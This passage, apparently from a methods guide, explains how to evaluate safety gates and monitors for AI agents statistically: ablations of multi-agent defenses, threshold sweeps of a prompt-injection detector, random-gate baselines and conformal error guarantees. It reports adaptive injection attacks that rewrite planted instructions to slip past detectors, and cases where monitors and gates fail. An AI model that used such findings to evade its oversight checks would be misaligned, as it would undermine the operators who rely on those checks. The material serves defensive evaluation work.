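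The questioning step's average effect of 0.4 points combines large gains and large losses. In a simulated trading firm, reading the other assessments lowered the accuracy of the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 49.0 points, and the questioning then restored 30.4. In a simulated rehabilitation clinic, the questioning lowered the accuracy of all three models by between 13 and 16 points. The 30.4-point gain is no reason for a developer who leaves out the shared assessments to add questioning, because without them there is no lost accuracy to restore.

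Dellibarda Varela and colleagues could explain the damage because they had recorded every vote. The trading sessions contained a conspicuous but harmless fault in a data feed. Agents that voted independently mostly ignored it. Once agents had read that their colleagues suspected the analyst who used the feed, many added that analyst to their votes, and the errors no longer canceled out. In two of the benchmarks, the researchers also reused the recorded sessions and reran only the vote for the shorter versions, so these comparisons are paired.

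They then recommended the version with only the first step, which beat the single evaluator in all nine combinations. Its lead is probably slightly overstated, because they chose it after seeing results on the same cases. But choosing the best of four versions is unlikely to explain the largest gain, which was 50 points.

### Testing every combination

In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) ran all eight combinations of three components that protect teams of agents. A local guard uses a language model to inspect an individual agent's inputs and tool calls. Rule checks use code to check, for example, which agents may contact each other. Semantic checks use a model to judge whether a message's content suits the agent's role. The figures below are attack success rates in percent over 6,615 attacked episodes from six benchmarks, with agents running on GPT-5.6-Terra.

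| Other components | Without the local guard | With the local guard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 7.8 |
| Rule checks | 26.4 | 7.7 |
| Semantic checks | 21.7 | 5.1 |
| Rule and semantic checks | 22.0 | 4.8 |

From these eight results, a reader can work out the credit that each design would have given, in percentage points.

| Component | Added first | Removed from the full system | Shapley value |
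|---|---|---|---|
| Local guard | 19.3 | 17.2 | 18.05 |
| Semantic checks | 5.4 | 2.9 | 3.95 |
| Rule checks | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

All three designs rank the components in the same order. The overlap looks modest in the overall rate, which averages very different benchmarks. The overlap was larger on AgentLeak, a test of whether agents leak private data. Attack success there was 23.1% with no defense, 10.2% with the local guard, 5.7% with the semantic checks and 4.4% with both. The local guard therefore lowered attack success by 12.9 points by itself, but by only 1.3 points when added to the semantic checks.

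The local guard's large lead also depends on the mix of benchmarks. More than a third of the attacked episodes come from OverThink, a single-agent question-answering test for which Kachuee and colleagues configured no rule or semantic checks. Only the local guard could help there, and it reduced attack success from 34.5% to zero. On the other five benchmarks combined, the local guard alone lowers attack success by about 11 percentage points and the semantic checks alone by about 8. For a company whose agents work in teams, those figures are more relevant than the 19.3 and 5.4 points measured across all six benchmarks.

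With the other two components in place, the rule checks lowered attack success from 5.1% to 4.8%. The margins of error are 0.6 and 0.5 percentage points, respectively, so the data are compatible with no effect. Kachuee and colleagues explain that most of these attacks used permitted routes and valid formats, and they still recommend rule checks for applications with explicit restrictions to enforce. That seems reasonable, since the value of rule checks can't be measured with attacks that break no rules.

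Only attack success is reported for the eight combinations. Agents with the full defense completed 48.4% of legitimate tasks, compared with 50.0% for undefended agents. This difference is within the margin of error, but if it is real, the experiment can't show which component caused it.

The number of combinations doubles with each additional component, so a system with 12 components has 4,096. Testing the full system, then removing each component and each pair of components in turn, takes only 79 configurations (1 + 12 + 66). This would detect two filters that stop the same attacks, but it would miss three that do, because at least one of them would always remain.

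### Twelve ablations in one table

The more components a tester removes, the more likely one of them will seem to matter by chance. In *Towards Selection as Power*, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) ran twelve ablations on a system for financial decisions. A scoring agent rates the available options, fixed rules select which ones a person will see, and a presentation gate blocks any that lack the required disclosures. The tests simulate attacks meant to bias the selection. The attack success rate was 0.453 with the complete system and 0.480 with the gate disabled. The researchers conclude that this kind of control is "functionally consequential".

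The number of runs is not reported, but the design and results suggest 75 attacked runs for nearly every version. There were three scenarios with five tasks each, and five kinds of attack. Running every task once with each attack and once without any would give 25 attacked runs and 30 runs in total per scenario. This is consistent with the results for every version listed except one, which combined several changes. In the others, the success rates in each scenario are multiples of 1/25 and the shares of blocked runs are multiples of 1/30. If each task was run this way, 34 attacks succeeded with the gate and 36 without it.

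Two extra successes in 75 runs can't be distinguished from noise. The difference is 2.7 points, and its 95% interval runs from about −13 to +19 if the two sets of runs are independent. Pairing the runs would not make the difference significant. Even if the version with the gate stopped two attacks that the other version missed, and missed none that the other version stopped, the p-value would be 0.5. The gate may still be useful, but this experiment provides almost no evidence either way.

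The same table has another example of this problem, involving a circuit breaker that halts output after repeated anomalies. Disabling the breaker raised attack success to 0.480, and so did making it much more sensitive. It is hard to see why both changes would help attackers equally, and chance easily explains the result. de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz call their rates indicative and acknowledge that they ran few repetitions.

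Removing a rule that keeps the selected options diverse increased attack success the most, from 34 to 43 of 75 attacks (0.573), with increases in all three scenarios. The p-value would be 0.004 if the rule had stopped all nine additional successful attacks and removing it caused no other attack to fail. It would be higher if more outcomes changed in both directions, so calculating it requires the results of the individual runs.

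Two ablations that tightened the requirements reduced attack success to zero, but only by blocking every output. Without the adjacent column of blocked runs, they would look like the best versions in the table.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Suppose a tester removes 12 components that do nothing at all and tests each removal at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gives p < 0.05 is:

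1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

In most ablation tables the tests are not independent, because every ablated version is compared with the same runs of the full system. This makes it somewhat less likely that the table contains any false finding. But if the full system does unusually well by chance in those runs, several useless components can look important at once. Running the full system more times than any single ablation reduces this risk.

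The Holm correction keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. For m comparisons, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that is above its cutoff. Only the comparisons before it count as significant.

To see why this works, suppose that k of the m components do nothing. When the procedure reaches the first of these, it has accepted at most m − k others, so the cutoff is at most 0.05/k. The chance that any of these k components has a p-value that small is at most k × 0.05/k, or 5%.

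*POIROT*, by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, reports 36 p-values for its ablation and does not mention a correction for multiple comparisons. Nine of the 36 compare the full protocol with the version that has only the first step. Three of the nine are below 0.001, and the next smallest is 0.027. If Holm's correction is applied to these nine, the three smallest are below their cutoffs of 0.0056, 0.0063 and 0.0071, but 0.027 is above the fourth cutoff of 0.0083. The three losses that remain significant are all on the simulated trading firm. The fourth, a loss of 21.3 points on the clinic, is no longer significant, although it may well be real.

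Correcting for 12 comparisons means the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0042. A tester then needs about 1.75 times as many runs to keep an 80% chance of detecting a given effect, according to the earlier formula. In a paired test where every changed result goes the same way, the minimum number of changed results needed for significance rises from 6 to 9.

A tester can avoid much of this loss of power by naming a primary comparison before the first run. For the purchasing agent, it might be the effect of removing the reviewer on attack success over the 100 attacked tasks, tested with McNemar's test. This comparison can use the full 5% level because the tester chose it before seeing any results. The tester can apply Holm's correction to the other eleven and treat any that pass as leads to confirm on new tasks. The plan has to specify the outcome and the set of tasks as well as the component,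 since choosing among three outcomes after the runs amounts to making three comparisons.

The Holm correction helps protect a company from keeping useless components, but it makes deleting useful ones more tempting because fewer components reach significance. The right test for simplifying the protocol is the non-inferiority test described earlier, which has to show that removing a component would raise attack success by less than an agreed margin. A company that plans to delete every component that passes should apply Holm to those tests too, since each one is another chance to remove something that matters.

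## Sweeping the threshold of a gate

An on/off ablation tests a gate at only one threshold. With its threshold at 60, the purchasing company's reviewer prevented 15 frauds and lost 8 legitimate purchases, but another threshold would have given different numbers. A threshold sweep measures the tradeoff between harm prevented and work lost across a range of thresholds.

The table below extends the example to other thresholds. For simplicity, it covers only the 20 frauds and 90 legitimate purchases that go through without the reviewer, and it assumes that held payments never go out.

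| Threshold | Payments held | Frauds prevented (of 20) | Purchases lost (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 8% | 8 | 1 |
| 60 | 21% | 15 | 8 |
| 80 | 40% | 17 | 27 |
| Above 100 | 100% | 20 | 90 |

Raising the threshold from 30 to 60 prevents 7 more frauds and loses 7 more purchases. Raising it from 60 to 80 prevents only 2 more frauds and loses another 19 purchases. If the company had chosen 80, an on/off test would have shown 17 frauds prevented and 27 purchases lost, and the company might have discarded a reviewer that works well at a lower threshold.

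### Drawing the curve

The most useful chart plots harm prevented against legitimate work completed, with each point labeled by its threshold. Curves for different reviewers can go on the same chart, even though a score of 60 from one may mean something quite different from a 60 from another. The chart should include the two extremes, where the gate never acts and where it always acts. Each point needs a confidence interval for both outcomes, and Wilson's formula suits such rates.

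Each point also needs a firing rate, which is the share of decisions on which the gate acts. The company can use it to estimate how many payments its staff would have to check and to see whether moving the threshold changed anything. The tester should measure the rate in the test itself, because a gate tuned to a certain rate on one set of data may fire at a different rate on another. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), a study of gates that decide when to adjust a language model's internal activity, makes this check and finds realized rates within 4 percentage points of their targets. The rate also depends on how common attacks are. The reviewer holds 21% of payments at a threshold of 60 partly because 20 of the 110 payments are frauds. It holds 8 of the 90 honest payments, so if nearly all payments were honest, it would hold about 9%.

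All the points come from the same tasks, so the tester should compare thresholds task by task. In this example, raising the threshold from 60 to 80 can only hold more payments, so every changed result goes in the same direction. Two fraud results and 19 purchase results change, and McNemar's test gives p = 0.5 for fraud and p = 0.000004 for purchases. The test therefore shows that the higher threshold loses purchases, but not that it prevents more fraud.

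If the software records the reviewer's score for every payment, the tester can calculate the whole table from a single run. This doesn't work when the gate's action affects what happens next. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) studied agents that pass a step to a larger model when a smaller one is uncertain. They chose the threshold using runs of the small model alone, and noted that uncertainty scores at later steps change once the large model has intervened. For a gate like this, the tester has to rerun the tasks at each threshold, so differences between thresholds include run-to-run variation.

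### Flat curves and staircases

A flat curve often means that the threshold had no effect in the test, not that the gate is robust. *MemTX* (2026), which proposes checks on what an agent stores in memory, reports identical safety results for confidence thresholds from 0.3 to 0.6. No record in the test had a confidence below 0.3, so a threshold of 0.3 was equivalent to removing the check. Above 0.6, the check began to block too much on the main set of tests. The change occurs at that point because the test's designers gave some records a confidence of exactly 0.6.

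In *NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for agents that use tools, the safety results were the same at every combination of two thresholds because fixed rules caught every unsafe plan. The study concludes that operators can adjust the thresholds without compromising safety. That holds for the plans tested, but the test included no unsafe plans that broke none of the rules, and catching those would depend on the thresholds. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) interprets its own flat result more cautiously, warning that it is not evidence that the threshold contributes to safety.

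A sweep can also produce a curve with steps. *POLAR* (2026) describes a gate that scores agents' plans and admits those that score at least 0.80. The 979 admitted plans had only four different scores: 0.810, 0.855, 0.990 and 1.000. Thresholds of 0.82 and 0.85 therefore reject the same plans, and a sweep in small increments would mostly repeat the same experiment. The analysis includes only admitted plans, so it can't show what a threshold below 0.80 would let through.

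### A gate in a game of Battleship

Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, swept the threshold of a gate in a program that plays Battleship. The study is about planning, not safety, but its gate follows a common pattern in which a decision goes to another model when a score is low. The study also shows how easily a small sweep can mislead.

The program has 40 shots and 15 questions to find ships that cover 14 squares of an 8 × 8 board, and 10% noise makes some of what it observes wrong. On every turn it calculates its confidence:

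c = 1 − (e₁ + e₂)/2

Here e₁ and e₂ are running averages of its prediction error and its calibration error, both of which measure how badly its recent expectations matched events. The gate opens when all four of these conditions hold:

1. The confidence c is below the threshold.
2. Confidence has been low for at least two turns in a row.
3. The waiting period of three turns since the last revision is over.
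4. A simulated preview predicts that a revision would improve play by at least a set minimum.

When the gate opens, a small language model, Gemma 4, can revise the program's strategy. Jung and Son first ran 18 games at each of four thresholds, then 54 games at the two extremes.

| Games | Threshold | Turns on which the gate opened | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| 18 | 0.5 | 0.0% | 50.0% |
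| 18 | 0.72 | 1.1% | 50.0% |
| 18 | 1.0 | 4.6% | 61.1% |
| 54 | 0 | 0.0% | 57.4% |
| 54 | 1.0 | 4.3% | 53.7% |

The firing rates explain much of the table. At thresholds of 0 and 0.5 the gate never opened, so both settings tested the same program. At 1.0, almost any level of confidence counted as low, but the gate still opened on fewer than 5% of turns because the other conditions also had to hold. The sweep therefore can't show what would happen if the language model intervened often. To find out, Jung and Son would have to relax the other conditions as well.

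In the 18-game experiment, the program won 11 games with the gate open and 9 with it shut, an apparent gain of 11.1 percentage points. If the games are independent, the 95% interval for the effect runs from about −21 to +43 points. In the 54-game experiment, the program won 29 games with the gate open and 31 with it shut, a loss of 3.7 points with an interval from about −22 to +15. The two estimates have opposite signs, and both results are compatible with no effect, a substantial benefit or a substantial harm.

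If the true win rates are p₁ = 31/54 and p₂ = 29/54, detecting the difference would take roughly 2,800 independent games per setting, about 50 times as many as in the larger experiment. This estimate comes from the earlier formula for the number of runs, with p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) in place of 2σ² and p₁ − p₂ as δ. Playing the same boards at both thresholds and comparing them in pairs could reduce the number.

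Jung and Son acknowledge that their sweep is sparse and that 54 games do not support tight intervals. They still describe the language model's effect as "bounded" and "non-monotonic", meaning that it is limited in size and does not move steadily in one direction. The intervals are too wide to bound the effect usefully, and the 54-game experiment has only two thresholds, which is too few to show a change of direction.

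The program also won fewer games with the gate shut than with no gate at all. It won 74.1% before Jung and Son added the layer that contains the gate, and 57.4% with the layer installed but the gate shut. They explain that adding the layer also changed how the program used its questions. The interval for the drop runs from about −1 to 34 points, so luck may account for some of it, but a tester who treated a threshold of 0 as removing the component would miss the drop. A sweep should therefore include a separate run with the component removed.

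### Overlapping intervals

Jung and Son's main result concerns a different component, a planning layer that simulates the effects of possible shots and questions before choosing one. Adding it raised the win rate from 50.0% (27 of 54 games) to 74.1% (40 of 54). The Wilson intervals, 37.1% to 62.9% and 61.1% to 83.9%, overlap between 61.1% and 62.9%, although Jung and Son say they do not and cite this as evidence for the effect.

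Two 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is significant. Suppose two independent estimates each have a standard error s. Their intervals stop overlapping when the estimates are 2 × 1.96s, or 3.92s, apart. But the standard error of the difference is √2 × s, so the difference becomes significant at the 5% level at 1.96 × √2 × s, or 2.77s. Estimates between 2.77s and 3.92s apart therefore differ significantly even though their intervals overlap.

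Many scientists wrongly conclude that two methods are equivalent because their error bars overlap. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* describes informal polls in which a large majority made this mistake about a difference that was significant. In a journal editorial, *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, Fisher (2026) still warns authors against it.

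Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, give two rules for comparing 95% intervals, which hold if the assumptions behind the intervals do. If the two intervals do not overlap, p for the difference is below 0.05. If one interval contains the other's estimate, p is above 0.05. Neither rule applies to the Battleship intervals, which overlap without either containing the other's estimate, so a reader has to calculate the interval for the difference. If the 54 games are independent, the interval for the 24-point gain is about 6 to 42 points, which excludes zero.

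The games may not be independent, however, because they consist of 18 boards with three seeds each, and some boards are probably easier than others. If all three games on a board always had the same result, the 54 games would contain only as much information as 18. The standard error would grow by a factor of √3, and the interval would widen to about −7 to 55. The real dependence is probably somewhere between full independence and this extreme. Both versions also played the same boards, so comparing them board by board might narrow the interval again. Readers would need the win counts for each board to do this calculation, so papers that report a sweep or an ablation on clustered tasks should include them.

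### A random gate that fires equally often

A gate can improve results simply by acting more often, even if its timing is poor. To check for this, a tester can replace the gate's decisions with random ones made at the same rate. At a threshold of 60, the purchasing company's reviewer holds 21% of payments. A gate that held 21% at random would prevent about 4 of the 20 frauds and lose about 19 of the 90 purchases. The reviewer prevents 15 frauds and loses 8 purchases, so its scores separate frauds from legitimate purchases better than chance.

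When a gate's decisions don't affect later steps, the average results of gates that decide at random form a straight line between the two ends of the sweep. The distance between the sweep's curve and this line shows how much the scores contribute. If the decisions do affect later steps, the tester has to run the random gates as well.

Some gates do no better than one that approves at random. *From Relevance to Execution Utility* (2026) tested gates that decide when an agent should carry out an optional skill. When the gates could approve only 20% of the possible uses, the best one kept 40% of the total reward, a random gate kept 19% and another gate kept 15%. When they could approve 40%, that last gate kept 40% of the reward and the random gate kept 41%.

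A gate can also be systematically wrong. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied gates that give an agent extra computation when it is uncertain. As uncertainty rose on one fact-checking task, the extra computation became more likely to help one model and less likely to help another. In environments where the signal was strong, reversing a gate's direction cut the success rate by 23 to 37 percentage points. A developer who moves a gate to a new model should therefore compare it with random decisions again.

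*ReDAct* tested the small model Qwen3-80B on 400 household tasks in a text-based simulation. Alone, the model succeeded 68.3% of the time. Passing its most uncertain steps to GPT-5.2 raised this to 80.8%, and passing random steps raised it to 77.0%. Using the larger model more often therefore accounts for about 9 of the 12.5 points gained. The remaining 3.8 points have a confidence interval of roughly −2 to 9 if the two sets of runs are independent. Because that interval includes zero, this comparison alone can't establish that choosing steps by uncertainty is better than choosing them at random. Uncertainty also did better in the other model pairings, which makes a real advantage more likely.

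Piatrashyn and colleagues matched the two gates in advance by aiming for five calls to the large model per task. They set the random gate's probability to five divided by the average number of steps. The large model's intervention changes the later scores, so the actual number of calls can differ from the target. Equal numbers of calls also don't guarantee equal costs. The uncertainty gate tended to call the large model late in failing tasks, when the prompts were longer, and it cost about 15% more in total than the random gate.

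*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) instead matched the random gate to the rate its own gate had actually reached. The system starts each computer task with a small model and hands it to Claude Opus 5 if the small model's internal states resemble those from its past failures. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Small model | Tasks handed over | Small model alone | Random gate | LEASH |
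|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 45% | 42.4 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 64% | 37.4 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| Nemotron-3 | 43% | 45.0 | 55.4 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51% | 51.9 | 63.3 | 69.9 |

LEASH beat the random gate by 6.6 to 11.9 points, although random handovers achieved between half and 71% of the total gain. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the lead was 11.9 points at the same handover rate and 9.1 at the same cost. Averaging over 10,000 random allocations removes the luck in which tasks the random gate hands over, but not the uncertainty from the benchmark's limited number of tasks.

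Part of that lead may also come from the small model's role after a handover, when it keeps watching Opus and can make Opus reconsider an action. With this observer disabled, the Qwen3.5 version completed 67.9% of tasks, only 6.2 points above the random gate. Wang and colleagues do not mention an observer in their description of the random gate. If it had none, about half of the 11.9-point lead comes from the observer rather than from choosing the right tasks. A matched random gate should keep everything else in the system, including whatever happens after the gate fires.

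### Three thresholds for an injection detector

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) reports a threshold sweep on an actual safety component. The detector uses the user's request and the surrounding text to estimate the probability that each sentence from a tool or web page is a planted instruction. It removes every sentence that scores above the threshold. The figures below are averages over the three parts of AgentDyn, a benchmark with long, complex tasks. The attacks are adaptive, meaning another model rewrites them to get past the defense.

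| Threshold | GPT-4o-mini: benign utility (%) | GPT-4o-mini: attack success (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash: benign utility (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash: attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 46.7 | 35.1 | 30.0 | 24.2 |
| 0.25 | 18.3 | 6.9 | 21.7 | 14.5 |
| 0.5 | 36.7 | 8.6 | 21.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.75 | 23.3 | 10.3 | 25.0 | 15.9 |

A higher threshold removes fewer sentences from the same text, so it should raise both benign utility and attack success. With GPT-4o-mini, attack success does rise, but benign utility is highest at the middle threshold. With Gemini, benign utility does not peak there, but attack success is lowest there. The threshold itself seems unlikely to cause these reversals.

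The scores for GPT-4o-mini are consistent with a single run of 60 legitimate tasks at each threshold, with 11, 22 and 14 tasks completed. If the results at 0.5 and 0.75 were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 13-point difference between them would be about −3 to +30 points. Comparing the results task by task might narrow the interval, but that requires the result of each task at both thresholds.

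Liu and colleagues also trained the detector with four different seeds and calculated 95% intervals from the spread. At the default threshold of 0.5, benign utility on AgentDyn was 36.7 ± 3.3%. This interval suggests that training and ordinary run-to-run variation don't explain the peak, though four seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread. The measured standard deviation was 2.1 points, but the true value could be as high as 7.8, which would make a gap of 13 points between two runs unsurprising. Something else may also have changed between the runs. Repeating the runs while alternating among all three thresholds would help separate these explanations.

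On the simpler AgentDojo benchmark, benign utility was 57.6 ± 7.7% at the default threshold, while the three thresholds gave 59.6%, 57.6% and 59.2%. Retraining the detector could therefore change utility there more than moving the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75. A company that plans to retrain its detector regularly would need to sweep several trained versions, because the curve for one version may not fit the next.

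The charts from Liu and colleagues make the sweep look smoother than it is because they connect only the Pareto-optimal thresholds, meaning those for which no other threshold does at least as well on both outcomes and better on one. For GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, 0.75 is left out because 0.5 has both higher utility and lower attack success. The two remaining points look like an ordinary trade-off, which hides the reversal. It is better to plot every threshold tested and mark the Pareto-optimal ones.

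Even a precise curve can overstate protection if the test uses a fixed set of attacks. In AgentDojo, none of the ready-made attacks succeeded against this detector, but 8.0% of the adaptive ones did.

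## Choosing a threshold and guaranteeing its error rate

A sweep shows the purchasing company what it would gain and lose at each threshold. To choose one, the company can calculate it from the costs of the two possible mistakes, or set a limit on the error rate and take the least restrictive threshold that meets it.

### A threshold from two costs

Suppose a gate estimates the probability p that a proposed payment is correct. Letting the payment through costs nothing if it is correct, and asking a person costs the same either way. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) times the cost of an error. Acting is therefore cheaper than asking when:

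p > 1 − (cost of asking)/(cost of an error)

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives this rule for language models that can either act on a prediction or hand the decision to a person. If an error is 20 times as bad as asking, the threshold is 1 − 1/20, or 0.95.

The rule assumes that the costs are known and that the person always decides correctly. It also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that 95% of the payments given a probability of 0.95 are correct. If only 90% are, acting on them costs 2 on average, twice as much as asking. Overestimating every probability by the same amount has the same effect as lowering the threshold by that amount. The company would first have to check how often payments with each reviewer score are correct, because a score of 60 is not a probability of 0.60.

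### The thresholds that models already apply

An agent that decides when to ask a person also has a threshold, even if nobody set one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated this threshold for eight models from four families. Their main tasks used records of human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films. The model first predicted the decision using a hint, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate it. The researchers varied the accuracy given in the hint, usually with 250 scenarios per condition, and fitted a line to find the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

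This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for GPT-5-nano, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 81% for Qwen3.5-397B. For two other models it was above 100%, because according to the fitted line they would escalate most decisions even with perfect accuracy. By the cost rule, a threshold of 53% suits errors that cost about twice as much as asking, and 91% suits errors that cost 11 times as much. The prompts in this part of the study mentioned no costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a developer who replaces one model with another may change the threshold without noticing.

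The researchers then removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but the average hid errors ranging from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. The inference is indirect, since a model that escalates for reasons other than low confidence will look underconfident.

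Telling a model how bad an error is relative to an escalation helped most when the model also reasoned at length. If an error is four times as bad, the right threshold is 75%. At this ratio, Qwen3.5-9B chose the option with the lower expected loss in 62.0% of cases when it wasn't told the ratio, 63.9% when it was, and 78.8% when it also used extended reasoning. GPT-5-mini improved from 64.7% to 87.1%. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B to calculate expected losses brought it close to 100%, even on the film task, which was not in its training data. Without the hint, the fine-tuned model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and was right only 48% to 68% of the time at the same ratio, because it had learned the arithmetic but not how to judge its own accuracy. Most of the eight models are small and all are now dated, so developers should repeat the measurement on the model they use.

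### Why the best point of a sweep looks too good

Without reliable probabilities, a tester may pick the threshold that did best in a sweep. Suppose the tester runs 100 tasks at each of five thresholds, and every threshold leads to 10 wrong decisions per 100 tasks in the long run.

| Threshold | True error rate | Errors observed in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 12 |
| 55 | 10% | 9 |
| 60 | 10% | 10 |
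| 65 | 10% | 6 |
| 70 | 10% | 13 |

The tester chooses 65 and reports an error rate of 6%, but on new tasks the rate will be about 10%. An underestimate of about this size is typical if the five results are independent, since the lowest of the five error counts averages 6.6. The underestimate is smaller when the tester calculates all five results from the same recorded scores, because neighboring thresholds then share most of their errors.

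Picking the least restrictive threshold that still looks safe has the same problem. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out that such selection favors estimates that understate the true risk.

*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* describes repeated sampling from one population. The questionnaire's best cutoff varied by chance from sample to sample, and small samples made the chosen cutoffs look more accurate than they were. When the researchers used the same cutoff for every sample, accuracy was similar to that in the full population. A developer who finds a different best threshold for each model or customer may likewise be seeing chance variation.

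The remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of tasks and measure its error rate on another. All versions of a task have to go into the same set, or the second set will partly repeat the first. If the tester adjusts the threshold after seeing the second result, the second set becomes selection data too, and measuring the error rate fairly requires a third set.

### Conformal risk control

A separate test set measures the error rate of a chosen threshold. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced, instead chooses the threshold so that the expected error rate stays within a limit, α. Suppose the purchasing company wants at most 1% of attempted frauds to succeed. It would proceed as follows:

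1. Freeze the purchasing model, the reviewer and everything else except the threshold.
2. Collect n attempted frauds that played no part in building or tuning the system. These are the calibration cases.
3. For each threshold, calculate the observed risk, which is the share of the n frauds that would pass.
4. Take the least restrictive threshold for which (n/(n + 1)) × observed risk + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.
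5. If no threshold qualifies, hold every payment.

If k frauds pass, the left side of the condition equals (k + 1)/(n + 1). The rule therefore adds one imaginary case in which the fraud succeeds. At α = 1%, even if no frauds pass, the condition holds only when 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.01, so at least 99 calibration cases are needed. With 199 cases, one fraud may pass.

To see why the rule works, suppose the company could add the next fraud to the n it already has and then choose the least restrictive threshold that lets through at most a share α of all n + 1. If the next fraud is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, its chance of passing is at most α. The company can't see that fraud's score in advance, so it counts the fraud as passing. This can only make the threshold stricter, so no additional frauds pass.

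The last step fails if a stricter threshold can let more frauds through, as seemed to happen in the sweep of the injection detector. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the risk can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the limit. Their simplest repair is to count a fraud as passing at a given threshold if it passes there or at any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that in such cases, with m thresholds to choose from, the excess over the limit is on the order of √(log(m)/n), so a fine grid needs more calibration data than a coarse one.

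An error limit also needs a stated denominator. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, applied the rule to a model that solves mathematics problems and withholds its doubtful answers. With 300 calibration problems and α = 6.5%, the rule allows at most 18 wrong answers. On the harder of two problem sets, wrong answers fell from 30.3% to 5.8% of all problems, which met the limit. But the model submitted answers to only about 22% of the problems, so roughly a quarter of its submitted answers were wrong. For the purchasing company, limiting missed frauds to 1% of all payments would be useless if fewer than 1% of payments were frauds, because a gate that never acted would meet the limit. The steps above therefore count only attempted frauds.

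### An average guarantee and a high-probability guarantee

Conformal risk control keeps the risk below α on average over all the calibration sets that the company might have collected, but the set it did collect may still give a bad threshold. At the threshold where exactly 1% of frauds would pass, the chance that none of 99 calibration frauds would pass is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. If none pass, the rule gives this threshold or a less restrictive one. More than a third of calibration sets of this size can therefore give a threshold with a true risk above 1%. Other sets give stricter thresholds, which bring the average down.

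A high-probability guarantee limits how often this happens. If the company fixes one threshold in advance, it needs 299 cases without a violation to be 95% confident that the risk is at most 1%, by the earlier bound for zero events. The table shows how many frauds may pass under each guarantee when the limit is 1%.

| Calibration frauds | Average guarantee | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | No threshold qualifies |
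| 299 | 2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 4 |

Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each threshold as a separate hypothesis test. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds, each has to pass at the 0.5% level, which takes 528 cases without a violation if the highest acceptable violation rate is 1%.

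A tester can avoid the correction by testing thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first failure. To approve any bad threshold, the tester would then have to wrongly approve the first bad one in the order, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The same guarantee holds without a fixed order if stricter thresholds never let more frauds through. The correction therefore matters most when the error rate can either rise or fall as the threshold gets stricter, or when the tester tunes several thresholds at once.

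The company may use the same data to choose the approved threshold that loses the fewest purchases. The limit on fraud still holds, but the number of lost purchases now has the selection bias described above and needs a fresh test.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), prefer the high-probability version when even a single violation would be serious and there are enough calibration cases. They used both versions to limit false alarms from monitors that check a model's output as it is generated. Their results show that a guarantee on one error rate doesn't by itself make a gate useful. At a false alarm rate of about 30% on correct solutions to mathematics problems, monitors that used a specialized checking model caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while monitors that used the solving model's own token probabilities caught about half.

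### What one threshold hides in a tool call

The fields in an agent's tool call carry different risks. In an email, text from a web page may properly influence the body but should not determine the recipient. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) compared a single limit for all fields with separate limits for each role, such as target (a recipient or an account), credential and content. They replayed recorded runs of six models on the AgentDojo and InjecAgent benchmarks. A violation occurs when the gate lets through a field that untrusted text has changed against the user's intent.

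Target fields made up about 12% of all fields. If every violation were in a target field, an average limit of 1% would allow violations in about 8% of target fields (1%/0.12). The measured gap between the overall and target-field rates was sometimes much larger. On InjecAgent, a gate with a 10% limit had an overall violation rate of 2.9% but let through every attacked target field.

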